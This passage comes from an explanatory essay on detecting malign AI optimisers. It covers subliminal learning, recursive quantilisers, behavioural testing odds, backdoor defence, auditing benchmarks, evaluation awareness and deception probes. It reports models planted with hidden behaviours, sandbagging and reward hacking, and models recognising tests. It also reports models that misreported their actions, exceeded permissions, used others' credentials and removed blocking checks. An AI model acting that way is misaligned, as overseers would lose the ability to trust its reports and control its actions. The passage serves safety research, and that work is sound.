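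The effect can be large. In an experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose cats in 3.1 per cent of its responses before training. It chose them in 2.9 per cent after training on numbers from an unbiased teacher, and in 91.1 per cent after training on numbers from a teacher biased towards cats.

It is also unreliable. Cloud and colleagues found it consistently in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in the open model they tested. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a simple preference transferred meaningfully in only one of four models, and that a more complex bias, "AI is superior to humans", did not transfer. The effect can also depend on the student's standing instructions. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent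 of its responses with the standing instructions from its training, but in 12.9 per cent without them, not far above the original model's 8.9 per cent.

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning was an artefact of LoRA, a training method that freezes a model's parameters and trains a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, disputed this after tuning the size of the training steps separately for each add-on. They found that the effect grew steadily stronger as the add-on got smaller. With 25,800 number sequences, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the whole model was trained. Training the whole model could also transfer the preference,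 but only with far more data.

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to teacher and student starting with the same parameters, so that learning to imitate the teacher on any data makes the student more like the teacher in general. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much this matters. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97 per cent of the students trained on a biased teacher's numbers chose the target animal with a higher probability than any control student. Their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters and had seen their original training data in different orders, only 19 per cent beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. So shared starting parameters aren't necessary, but transfer is usually much weaker without them.

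Feng and colleagues also studied a related method that is closer to Demski's scenario, because the model selects data instead of writing them. Researchers start with an existing collection of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They measure how much an instruction such as "You love owls" increases a teacher model's preference for the preferred response, then train a student on the pairs with the largest increase. The student can acquire the bias even though nobody wrote any of the responses to express it.

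But these teachers were not trying to influence anyone, whereas Demski worries about ancestors that deliberately choose successors with hidden faults. The researchers could also reveal the students' preferences by asking simple questions. The experiments show that inspecting what one model passes to another may not reveal its effects. They don't show that a malign optimiser could pass on a complicated goal this way, and the failure of the more complex bias is some evidence that this would be difficult.

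### Systems that answer questions about themselves

*Recursive Quantilizers II* replaces bundles with question-answering systems. People can ask one of these systems an ordinary question, but they can also ask it for a value function that scores question-answering systems, or for a trusted distribution of such systems. The process no longer starts with a population that people can judge only by its descendants. People supply an initial trusted distribution and an initial value function, and the system builds on them:

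1. It quantilises the people's distribution using the people's value function.
2. It trains a faster model to produce similar question-answering systems. Demski calls this step *distillation*.
3. It draws two question-answering systems from this model, asks one for a value function and the other for a trusted distribution, and quantilises again. This step is *amplification*.
4. It distils the result and repeats the process, ideally until another round would change nothing.

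Demski adapted recursive quantilisation from Paul Christiano's *iterated amplification*, in which a person answers hard questions with a model's help and the model then learns to imitate the assisted person. A human decides how to use the model at every stage, which may make the method safer but could limit what it can achieve. Demski's version lets the systems improve how they reason, as long as earlier systems would approve of the changes. For example, a system might learn useful concepts that no human has, and use them if it can justify this by standards that people originally taught it.

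The new design fixes two faults. One is that the bundle design never changed its rule for turning feedback into evidence, so the system couldn't use a better understanding of people to interpret them better. The new design lets the system reinterpret feedback repeatedly, as Demski described in his exchange with Shah.

The other repair concerns malign ancestors. The first round favours systems that judge other systems as people do, so people's verdicts can generalise to the starting population too. People can also penalise systems that tolerate bad ones, and systems that tolerate those tolerant systems. A separate process selects each system's evaluator, so no system evaluates itself.

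This makes vanishing ancestors less likely but doesn't rule them out. Like the malign screener, a malign system could fit every label, get through the first round and then choose successors with subtle faults. The quantiliser's bound still limits the risk in the first round.

### Losing the bound

By the end of *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski suspected that quantilisers were the wrong starting point. His first reason is that repetition destroys their guarantee. If each round selects the top fraction q of the previous round's output, the bound after n rounds is c/qⁿ. With c = 0.000001 and q = 0.1, it grows like this:

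| Rounds | Upper bound on the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 1 |

With a bound of 1, the theorem no longer excludes catastrophe, though catastrophe isn't certain. If the ranking didn't change, taking the top tenth six times would be the same as taking the top millionth once, so a long series of cautious selections can amount to one very aggressive selection.

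Demski thought the total risk might stay small if each round made the system better at recognising catastrophes, because later rounds might then add less and less risk. For example, if the first round adds a risk of 0.001 and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total stays below 0.002, however many rounds there are. In the comments, he suggested requiring every new system to have a much lower chance of catastrophe than the last, perhaps half. But earlier systems would have to estimate that chance, so one bad estimate could undermine the safety of every later system. He had no argument that the systems would improve fast enough.

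### Starting in the right place

The process can also drift away from what people value. Each new system depends on a value function from one parent and a trusted distribution from another, and if either is bad enough, the new system will be bad too. Suppose for simplicity that a system is good only if both its parents are good. If 99 per cent of systems are good at the start, about 72 per cent will be good after five rounds, and only about one in 30,000 after ten.

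The process therefore has to correct errors faster than it creates them. Demski calls the set of starting points from which this happens a *basin of attraction*. As an illustration, suppose e measures how wrong the systems' values are and each round changes it to 4e². Starting from 0.2, the error shrinks to 0.16, 0.10 and then 0.04. Starting from 0.3, it grows to 0.36, then 0.52, and then passes 1. Any starting error below 0.25 is in the basin, so near that threshold a small difference decides whether further rounds help or harm.

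The system needs enough human feedback to start within the basin. Demski expects that a system with very little feedback would produce nonsense after several rounds, because it would have learned too little to pursue anything coherently. A system with a moderate amount is more dangerous, since it might become highly capable but malign. He hopes that with enough feedback, the process would reach a good result regardless of the details.

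In practice, people would want to alternate between giving feedback and running more rounds. If they ran too many rounds too early, a partly trained system could conclude that people were mistaken about something important and disregard their feedback. Nobody knows how to tell when the process is nearing that point.

Demski also doubts that a suitable trusted distribution exists. There may be many coherent sets of values besides the intended one, each with a basin of attraction of similar size. Suppose one random system in a million fits people's feedback well enough to start in the right basin, but one in a thousand starts in some other, catastrophic basin. Finding the good system requires a q of about one in a million, while c is one in a thousand. The ratio c/q is 1,000, so the bound gives no guarantee.

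In the comments, Demski proposed sampling only small modifications of the current system. It would then be acceptable for catastrophic systems to be common overall, as long as they were rare among small modifications of a good system. But a small change can have large consequences later. For example, a system might keep its own values but change one answer to favour successors with the opposite values. Checking its successors would catch this, but the same problem could appear a generation later. He also suggested stopping the process whenever it can't find a clear improvement, which would limit drift but might end it early.

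### Later work on mild optimisation

Demski also questioned whether quantilisers suit his purpose. They select one system at a time, so they don't naturally combine experts that each model part of the world. They also rebuild the standard for good reasoning in every round, with no guarantee that it stays consistent between rounds. His later work on defining inner alignment didn't depend on quantilisers, though the 2024 essay on value learning returned to his design.

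*Quantilization*, a reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes quantilisers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Other researchers have continued to study the broader idea of optimising less hard. Related work that LessWrong lists under the same heading includes Jobst Heitzig's SatisfIA, a project on AI that satisfies a goal "without overdoing it".

Language model developers already use similar caution. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* pointed out that standard training on human feedback penalises a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The commenter thought Taylor's important contribution was her proof that quantilisation is optimal, since staying close to a safe policy is not specific to quantilisers.

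The practical methods most similar to quantilisers choose among several outputs from one model. In *best-of-N* selection, a model produces N candidates and a scorer picks the highest-rated one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that this fails when the scorer is accurate only for typical outputs, and proposes lowering a candidate's score when that score is uncertain. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) instead proposes hedging by making the choice partly random.

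*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests partly random selection on models that control robots. In one setting, the scorer's predictions overestimated how strongly the robots responded to commands. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely. Choosing the highest-scoring of 75 candidates raised this to 48.7 per cent, and choosing at random while favouring high scores raised it to 53.0 per cent. Favouring high scores only very slightly lost most of the gain, so the selection has to be neither too strong nor too weak.

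These methods avoid the problems of repeated selection because the chosen output doesn't become the next scorer or the next source of candidates. But for the same reason, they don't do what Demski's design was meant to do, which was to learn how to judge and how to learn to judge.

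## Detecting malign optimisers from behaviour

Demski's designs depend on people being able to recognise at least some malign systems. The easiest way to look for one is to give a system inputs and watch what it does, which doesn't require understanding what happens inside it.

### What a clean test is worth

Suppose the company wants to know whether its new answerer is malign. Bayes' law, written in terms of odds, gives the effect of any set of test results:

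odds of malign after testing = odds before testing × P(results | malign) / P(results | benign)

If a malign answerer and a benign one would give the same answer to every test question, the fraction is 1, and the odds don't change however many questions the company asks. A deceptively aligned model, which behaves well to protect a different objective, would aim to give the same answers as a benign one.

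A less careful model might slip occasionally. If it departs from good behaviour on a random fraction p of inputs, the chance that N random tests include at least one departure is:

P(exposed) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p at one in a million, 100,000 tests have about a 9.5 per cent chance of exposing the model. If the company initially put the chance that the answerer was malign at 1 per cent, 100,000 clean results should lower that only to about 0.91 per cent. The company would need about three million tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a departure. A service that answers ten million questions a day would produce about ten departures daily. All of this assumes that testers recognise a departure when they see one, which is optimistic for something like a subtly wrong medical answer.

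The company can do far better if it can guess which subject prompts the misbehaviour. Suppose the answerer misbehaves on one in 100 questions about replacing it with a newer version, and on no other questions. Asking 300 questions on that subject would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. But if the company guesses the wrong subject, it learns almost nothing from the 300 questions.

Some triggers may be impossible to guess. If a model misbehaved only once it had the result of a long calculation that it spread over a year of normal use, as in the traffic-control example from *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a month of testing would not reveal the problem.

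### Formal limits

No algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will behave malignly. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Someone could write a question-answering program that answers honestly while running a second program in the background, and turns harmful only if the second program stops. A detector that was right about all such question-answering programs could also tell whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

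This result matters less for trained networks than it might seem. It applies only to a detector that must be right about every program, and the company could use one that rejects anything doubtful. A network with a fixed number of layers also always finishes its calculation, so in principle the company could try every input up to some length. In practice this would take too much computation, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens.

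*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant behaviour in a classifier that no efficient test will detect. In some cases this holds even if the inspector has the weights and the training data.

#### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore give the defender an easier job. The defender doesn't have to certify a whole model in advance, but only to judge one input when the model receives it. They describe this as a game:

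1. An attacker chooses a source of inputs and a normal function f that answers yes or no.
2. Chance picks one input from that source as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a second function, f\*, which gives the opposite answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, along with a full description of the function, and has to say which pair it is.

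A defender with unlimited computing power can train new functions on small samples of the suspect function's answers, then run them on the suspect input. Because f\* differs from f so rarely, most samples will contain no inputs where the two differ, so most of the new functions learn to behave like f. If most of them give a different answer from the suspect function, the defender rejects the input.

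How well the voting method works depends on how flexible the functions are. Their *VC dimension*, d, is the largest number of inputs on which functions of this kind can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the method fails with a probability of at most about 15dε. If ε is one in a million, this bound is 1.5 per cent when d is 1,000, but when d is a million it is above 1 and guarantees nothing. They also prove that no defender can do much better in general. Large networks can fit an enormous number of arbitrary labels, so the bound probably guarantees nothing for a modern language model.

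The voting method can also take exponentially long. Christiano and colleagues show that if a fast algorithm can learn the functions, a fast defence also exists. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defence exists for logic circuits of reasonable size, because the attacker can scramble the circuit to hide the change.

Defence can sometimes be much easier than learning. A decision tree answers by asking a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an endpoint. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, only about one random input in a million will reach an endpoint 30 or more questions deep. The defender can detect such a suspicious input by following a single path through the tree. This defence relies on how the tree reached its answer, so it is already a simple kind of internal inspection.

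#### Where the assumptions fail

Christiano and colleagues study planted behaviour as an analogy for deceptive alignment, but they say the analogy is imperfect. In the game, the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a deceptive model's architecture and training data would determine its trigger. The voting method is also unsatisfying here because it trains new models to imitate the suspect one, and if training produced a deceptive model the first time, it might produce a similar one again.

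Other differences favour the company. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the deliberate scrambling in their proof, although trained networks may be obscure in a looser sense. The company also has the whole record of training, which the defender in the game lacks. In the scrambled-circuit example, a defender who had the original secret key could easily find the trigger.

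Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives another reason to think that training rarely produces cryptographic triggers. Kaneko considers an attacker who can plant a trigger only by labelling training examples. If training on those labels teaches the model a general rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training procedure.

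Kaneko tested this on four open language models with sequences of 16 numbers. One secret rule depended on the number in one hidden position. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models followed the rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions reached 85 to 93 per cent. The other rule combined all 16 positions using secret weights. With this rule, both sides did no better than guessing on new sequences. The attackers' models still got 82 to 87 per cent of their training examples right, because they had memorised the examples without learning the rule.

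This defence's weakness is that it needs examples of triggers. When Kaneko's defenders had to find their own with an existing search tool, they succeeded if a trigger required up to eight strings to appear together, but mostly failed if it required ten. The company has the same problem with its answerer. One clear example of misbehaviour could lead to many others, but 100,000 random tests might not produce the first one.

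### Hunting for planted behaviours

Researchers have also planted hidden behaviours in language models to see whether others could find or remove them. In the best-known early case, the 2024 "sleeper agents" study, Hubinger and others trained models on poisoned data to misbehave when a trigger appeared, and the behaviour survived later safety training. Good behaviour after such training is therefore weak evidence that a hidden fault is gone, though the study doesn't show that ordinary training would create one.

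In an *auditing game*, people investigate a model without knowing what is hidden in it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such games from 2025. In one, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit its reward process and to conceal that objective, and three of four teams found the objective. In the other, access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on capability tests. Such models are hard to detect from behaviour because a model that hides an ability can give the same wrong answers as one that lacks it.

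People can play an auditing game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a benchmark that an AI investigator can attempt repeatedly. They started with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. Some copies always flattered the user, for example, and others subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that displayed it or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations produced 56 models.

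The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It did this 16 times for each model with each set of tools. In the last three rows below, a helper model also wrote varied prompts for the investigator.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor that acts out test scenarios | 30.9% |
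| Making the model continue a reply that someone else has started | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue plain text outside a chat | 58.0% |

Without the helper, the last three tools were no better than ordinary chat. The investigator often ignored them or used them badly. In two thirds of the runs where it could have made the model continue plain text, it never did. The Petri summaries may have hurt its performance by drawing its attention to the wrong possibilities. Tools that read or changed the models' internal activity did worse overall than the best three in the table.

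One of the planted behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When it made the model write users' messages, the imaginary users repeatedly claimed to work at Anthropic. That clue let the investigator test how the model treated people from different AI companies, and it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

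These success rates can go into the odds formula. Suppose an audit finds 58 per cent of malign models and never flags a benign one. A clean audit would lower a 1 per cent probability that a model is malign to about 0.42 per cent. The tools' average success rate was only 22.2 per cent for models trained on conversations and with the stronger method against confessing, so a clean audit of one of those would lower the same 1 per cent to about 0.78 per cent.

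Even these figures may be too high. Every model had a planted behaviour and the investigator could make ten guesses, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an audit would wrongly flag a harmless model. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than a fault that emerges gradually. On the other hand, much stronger investigators than Claude Haiku 4.5 are now available, and they might do better.

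### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers at OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more and more about grading and oversight during some training meant to improve their capabilities. They call such reasoning *metagaming*, and it increased in games and capability tests as well as in alignment tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment evaluations.

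If a malign answerer can tell tests from real use, even a large number of tests can be nearly useless. Suppose it misbehaves on 1 per cent of the inputs it takes for real use, and never on those it takes for tests. If it mistakes one test in 100 for real use, the company should see it misbehave about ten times in 100,000 tests. If it mistakes only one in a million, the chance of seeing it misbehave even once in those 100,000 tests falls to about 0.1 per cent. Making tests more realistic may therefore help more than running more of them.

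Tests are hard to keep realistic as models improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models are better at spotting artificial data and obstacles that seem designed to test them. OpenAI sometimes starts from real conversations with identifying details removed and asks different models to continue them. But another model has to simulate the responses of any software tools, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the situation is artificial.

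Evaluation awareness doesn't always make models look safer. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that OpenAI published in November 2026, in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

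The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain part of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models.

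A malign model that misunderstood a test might fail it and attract attention. But as models get better at guessing what testers want, a good score will be weaker evidence of how they behave at other times.

Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report, reports that evaluation awareness is also much higher in Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He thinks it is unclear how much this affected the results, and sees evidence in both directions. In one case, Argon decided against hijacking a compiler (a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run) because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". It made the right choice, but its stated reason might not apply where it expected nobody to find out.

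### Tests of current models

In 2026, OpenAI's tests caught some model failures and missed others. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model trained for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. A long task gives a model many chances to do something unwanted, so tests made of short tasks can easily miss such behaviour.

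Tests did stop a release in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and alignment. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original *Wall Street Journal* report did not name.

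The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep a model within its permissions while still letting it push through obstacles. This suggests that training may have rewarded finishing the task more reliably than it rewarded asking permission, which would explain the model's behaviour without a hidden long-term plan. "Deceptive" in these reports means that the model misreported its actions, which is not enough to show deceptive alignment.

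The case shows that behavioural tests can work when a fault is common enough to appear in them. A better score from the next version would be harder to interpret. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to investigate the cause, keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour. This might remove the fault or teach the model to misbehave only when nobody is likely to notice. Both outcomes could produce the same improvement on the original tests.

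OpenAI now also does targeted testing on a large scale, using AI auditors to search for failures too rare to appear in ordinary use. The auditors change a task or its environment, see how the model responds, and adjust their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. These findings are informative, but a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret without knowing how often the auditors would find a fault that was there.

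Developers still have to reach an overall judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk remains low for the later Mythos 5.2, but he thinks such assessments rest on a general impression of a lot of data. This is hard to avoid because, when clean test results barely change the odds that a model is malign, the conclusion depends mostly on how likely people thought that was before testing.

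### Fewer outputs at higher levels

These tests all examine models that answer people or act for them. The company's judge produces verdicts, and its judge-trainer produces judges, so the company has much less behaviour to examine at these levels. Suppose each learner goes wrong on one output in 1,000, and the company can always recognise a bad output when it checks one:

| Learner | Outputs the company checks in a year | Chance of seeing at least one bad output |
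|---|---|---|
| Answerer | 100,000 answers | Nearly 100% |
| Judge | 3,000 scores, against careful human verdicts | 95% |
| Judge-trainer | 10 judges | 1% |

The company could run the judge-trainer thousands of times on small invented sets of ratings, but those would be easier to recognise as tests.

Bad verdicts are also harder to recognise than bad answers. Suppose a good judge disagrees with careful human panels about 10 per cent of answers because opinions differ. A malign judge that adds one deliberately false score in 10,000 would disagree about roughly 10.01 per cent. A sample of 3,000 scores would have only a 26 per cent chance of including any false scores, and a single one would be lost among about 300 ordinary disagreements. The company would need about 36 million human verdicts to tell the two rates apart with reasonable confidence.

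Targeted tests can avoid some of this work. If the company suspects that a judge scores flattering answers too highly, it can submit two versions of an answer that differ only in how flattering they are. The two versions should get the same score, so nobody has to decide what the correct score is. The company can make as many pairs as it likes, but it first has to guess what the judge favours. It can also look for strange habits in the answerers that the judge has trained, though these could have other causes.

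Methods that work on answerers may not work on judges. The three best tools in AuditBench all make a model write freely, whereas a judge that returns a score from 1 to 10 gives at most 3.3 bits of information per score. If the judge is a language model, the company could make it write text too, but that text might not show how it scores answers. Christiano and colleagues' voting method needs only outputs, but many of them, and ten judges are far too few to learn what a normal judge-trainer would produce.

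AuditBench also gives a reason to doubt that skill at detecting malign behaviour transfers easily between levels. The average success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, though the base model and the 14 planted behaviours were the same. A judge-trainer may differ from an answerer in its task, outputs and internal design as well as its training.

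Two of the planted behaviours are closer to the higher levels. In one, a model that writes reward functions for other systems builds in flaws that let those systems collect reward without doing the task. In the other, a model hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when it believes it is producing training data. Both models could corrupt systems that learn from their output. However, an AuditBench investigator can question the model that writes the reward functions, while the company might have to find the same kind of flaw from a finished judge's scores alone.

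## Detecting malign optimisers from their internal computation

Because the company owns the network, it can record both a finished judge's scores and the numbers the judge computes on the way to each score. A malign judge and a benign one may agree on every score in a test and still differ in these numbers.

### Training a probe

As a network reads text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for each token, called *activations*. The simplest detector is a linear probe, the tool that researchers used to read planned moves from the Sokoban agents. It multiplies each activation h by a weight w, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

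score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

If two activations are 2 and 1, their weights are 1.5 and −1, and the constant is −0.5, the score is 1.5 and the probability is about 82 per cent. A real probe may use thousands of activations.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes like this on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Building a detector this way takes five steps:

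1. Collect labelled examples. Kumar gave the models factual questions with an instruction to answer either honestly or falsely, and collected 1,000 examples of each kind.
2. Record the activations. Kumar took them from every layer at the last token of each answer.
3. Fit the weights, so that deceptive examples score high and honest ones score low. Kumar used 60 per cent of the examples for this.
4. Set a threshold, such as the score that only 1 per cent of honest examples exceed.
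5. Test the probe on new examples.

Researchers usually measure a probe's performance by its *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest examples higher than deceptive ones. On new answers to the same kind of question, Kumar's best probes reached at least 0.998 at every model size.

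Probes also take very little computation to run. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, who trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, such as requests for investment advice. Their best probes performed about as well as language models trained for the same task, with up to a million times less computation. A learner that has to screen a huge number of hypotheses would need a method that uses this little computation.

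### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if malign models are rare. Suppose the company screens 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 is malign. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the malign models and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the benign ones:

| | Malign models | Benign models |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 |

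Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9 per cent, are correct. The detector is still useful, because a model that passes has about a one in 20,000 chance of being malign. The company could run a second detector on the models that raised an alarm. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 90 malign and 10 benign models would fail both, so 90 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. But if both detectors react to the same irrelevant feature, the same benign models may fail twice.

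A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive runs when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification in the work of AI agents. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8 per cent of deceptive runs at a threshold that gave false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent. False alarms also add up over a run. At 1 per cent per turn, about 18 per cent of harmless 20-turn runs would raise at least one, if the errors were independent.

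The agents in this test used Google's Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed Gemini's transcripts. The probe could therefore detect signs of deception in the transcripts that were reflected in GLM's activations, but not anything computed only inside Gemini.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) trained a separate set of probes on each of eight models with hidden goals. The best type of probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 and, at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, caught a median of 40 per cent of the lies about the hidden goals. A method based on the model's own report of whether it had answered truthfully caught 39 per cent, so access to the activations added very little here. The probes did worst on a model that deliberately failed at maths, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.64.

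### Carrying a detector to new cases

A detector used at several levels of learning has to work on cases unlike those it was trained on. The closest empirical evidence comes from testing detectors on kinds of deception and models that were not in their training data.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, ran one of the best-known tests. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues there trained several kinds of probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports that they then tested the probes on situations outside the training data. In some, a model concealed insider trading, and in others it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. Logistic regression, the method in the formula above, was best at separating deceptive responses from transcripts that had nothing to do with deception. Kumar quotes an AUROC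 of 0.999 for these probes.

That comparison doesn't show what the probes actually detected. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists the Apollo probes among several that responded to something other than lying, in their case scenarios related to deception. Other probes responded to negation, the style of the text or how probable its words were. A probe like Apollo's might raise an alarm whenever the company's judge graded an answer about fraud, even if the judge graded it honestly.

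#### From one kind of deception to another

Kumar measured transfer between three kinds of deception. In the first, the model followed instructions to give false answers to factual questions. In the second, it played a deceptive character. In the third, its stated answer contradicted what its answers to other questions suggested it believed. The table gives the AUROC for the 27-billion-parameter model.

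| Probe learned from | Tested on false answers | Tested on roleplay | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Roleplay | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe was nearly perfect on its own kind of deception, but only one of the six transfers clearly beat guessing. In the transfer that scored 0.15, the probe gave the honest example the higher score about 85 per cent of the time, which would mislead anyone who trusted it. Transfer was sometimes much better in a smaller model with 4 billion parameters, where the roleplay probe reached 0.85 on contradicted beliefs. Kumar checked whether the probes failed because each kind of deception showed up best in a different layer, but changing layers didn't help.

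The probe for false answers may have detected an intention to deceive, or simply the instruction to do so, rather than lying itself. In 29 to 41 per cent of Kumar's "deceptive" examples, the model answered correctly despite being instructed to lie, and the probe detected these examples just as well as the real lies. A deceptively aligned model would have no instruction to deceive in its prompt.

But Kumar also found that training on more varied examples can help. For the largest model, a probe trained only on ordinary text did no better than chance when the style changed, for example to pirate speech or formal prose. After training on four styles as well as ordinary text, probes for the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models averaged 0.98 on four other styles. This suggests that the company should label some judges as well as answerers, rather than hope that a probe for answerers will transfer,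 although judging differs from answering by more than style.

Removing misleading parts of the activations may also help. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) broke the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into components, each a direction along which the training activations varied. A language model rated how likely each component was to reflect deception in general, based on examples with very high or low values on it. They then trained probes on the highest-scoring components only. This closed 78 per cent of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best performance they measured for comparison on a test about insider trading, but only 25 per cent on a test where models deliberately performed badly. The components that an ordinary probe relied on most seemed to reflect surface features of its training data, while those that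 transferred seemed more abstract.

#### From prompted lies to trained ones

Most probes learn from models told to lie, but a malign model would lie because of its training. *Did you lie?* (2026) compares the two. The researchers tested four detectors on prompted lies from 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and all four tended to do better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to lie and used the models' written reasoning to confirm that the models believed something other than what they said. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes, so guessing gives 0.5. Detectors based on activations or on the probabilities of the model's words had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones.

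Detectors fail in similar ways on larger collections of lies. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains 72,863 honest and dishonest responses from four models. One of its seven datasets comes from questions about hazardous knowledge. According to *The Geometry of Lies*, the only probe that detected the lies in this dataset had been trained on the benchmark itself. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that detectors transfer especially badly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie, which is when people most need evidence from inside the model.

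#### From one model family to another

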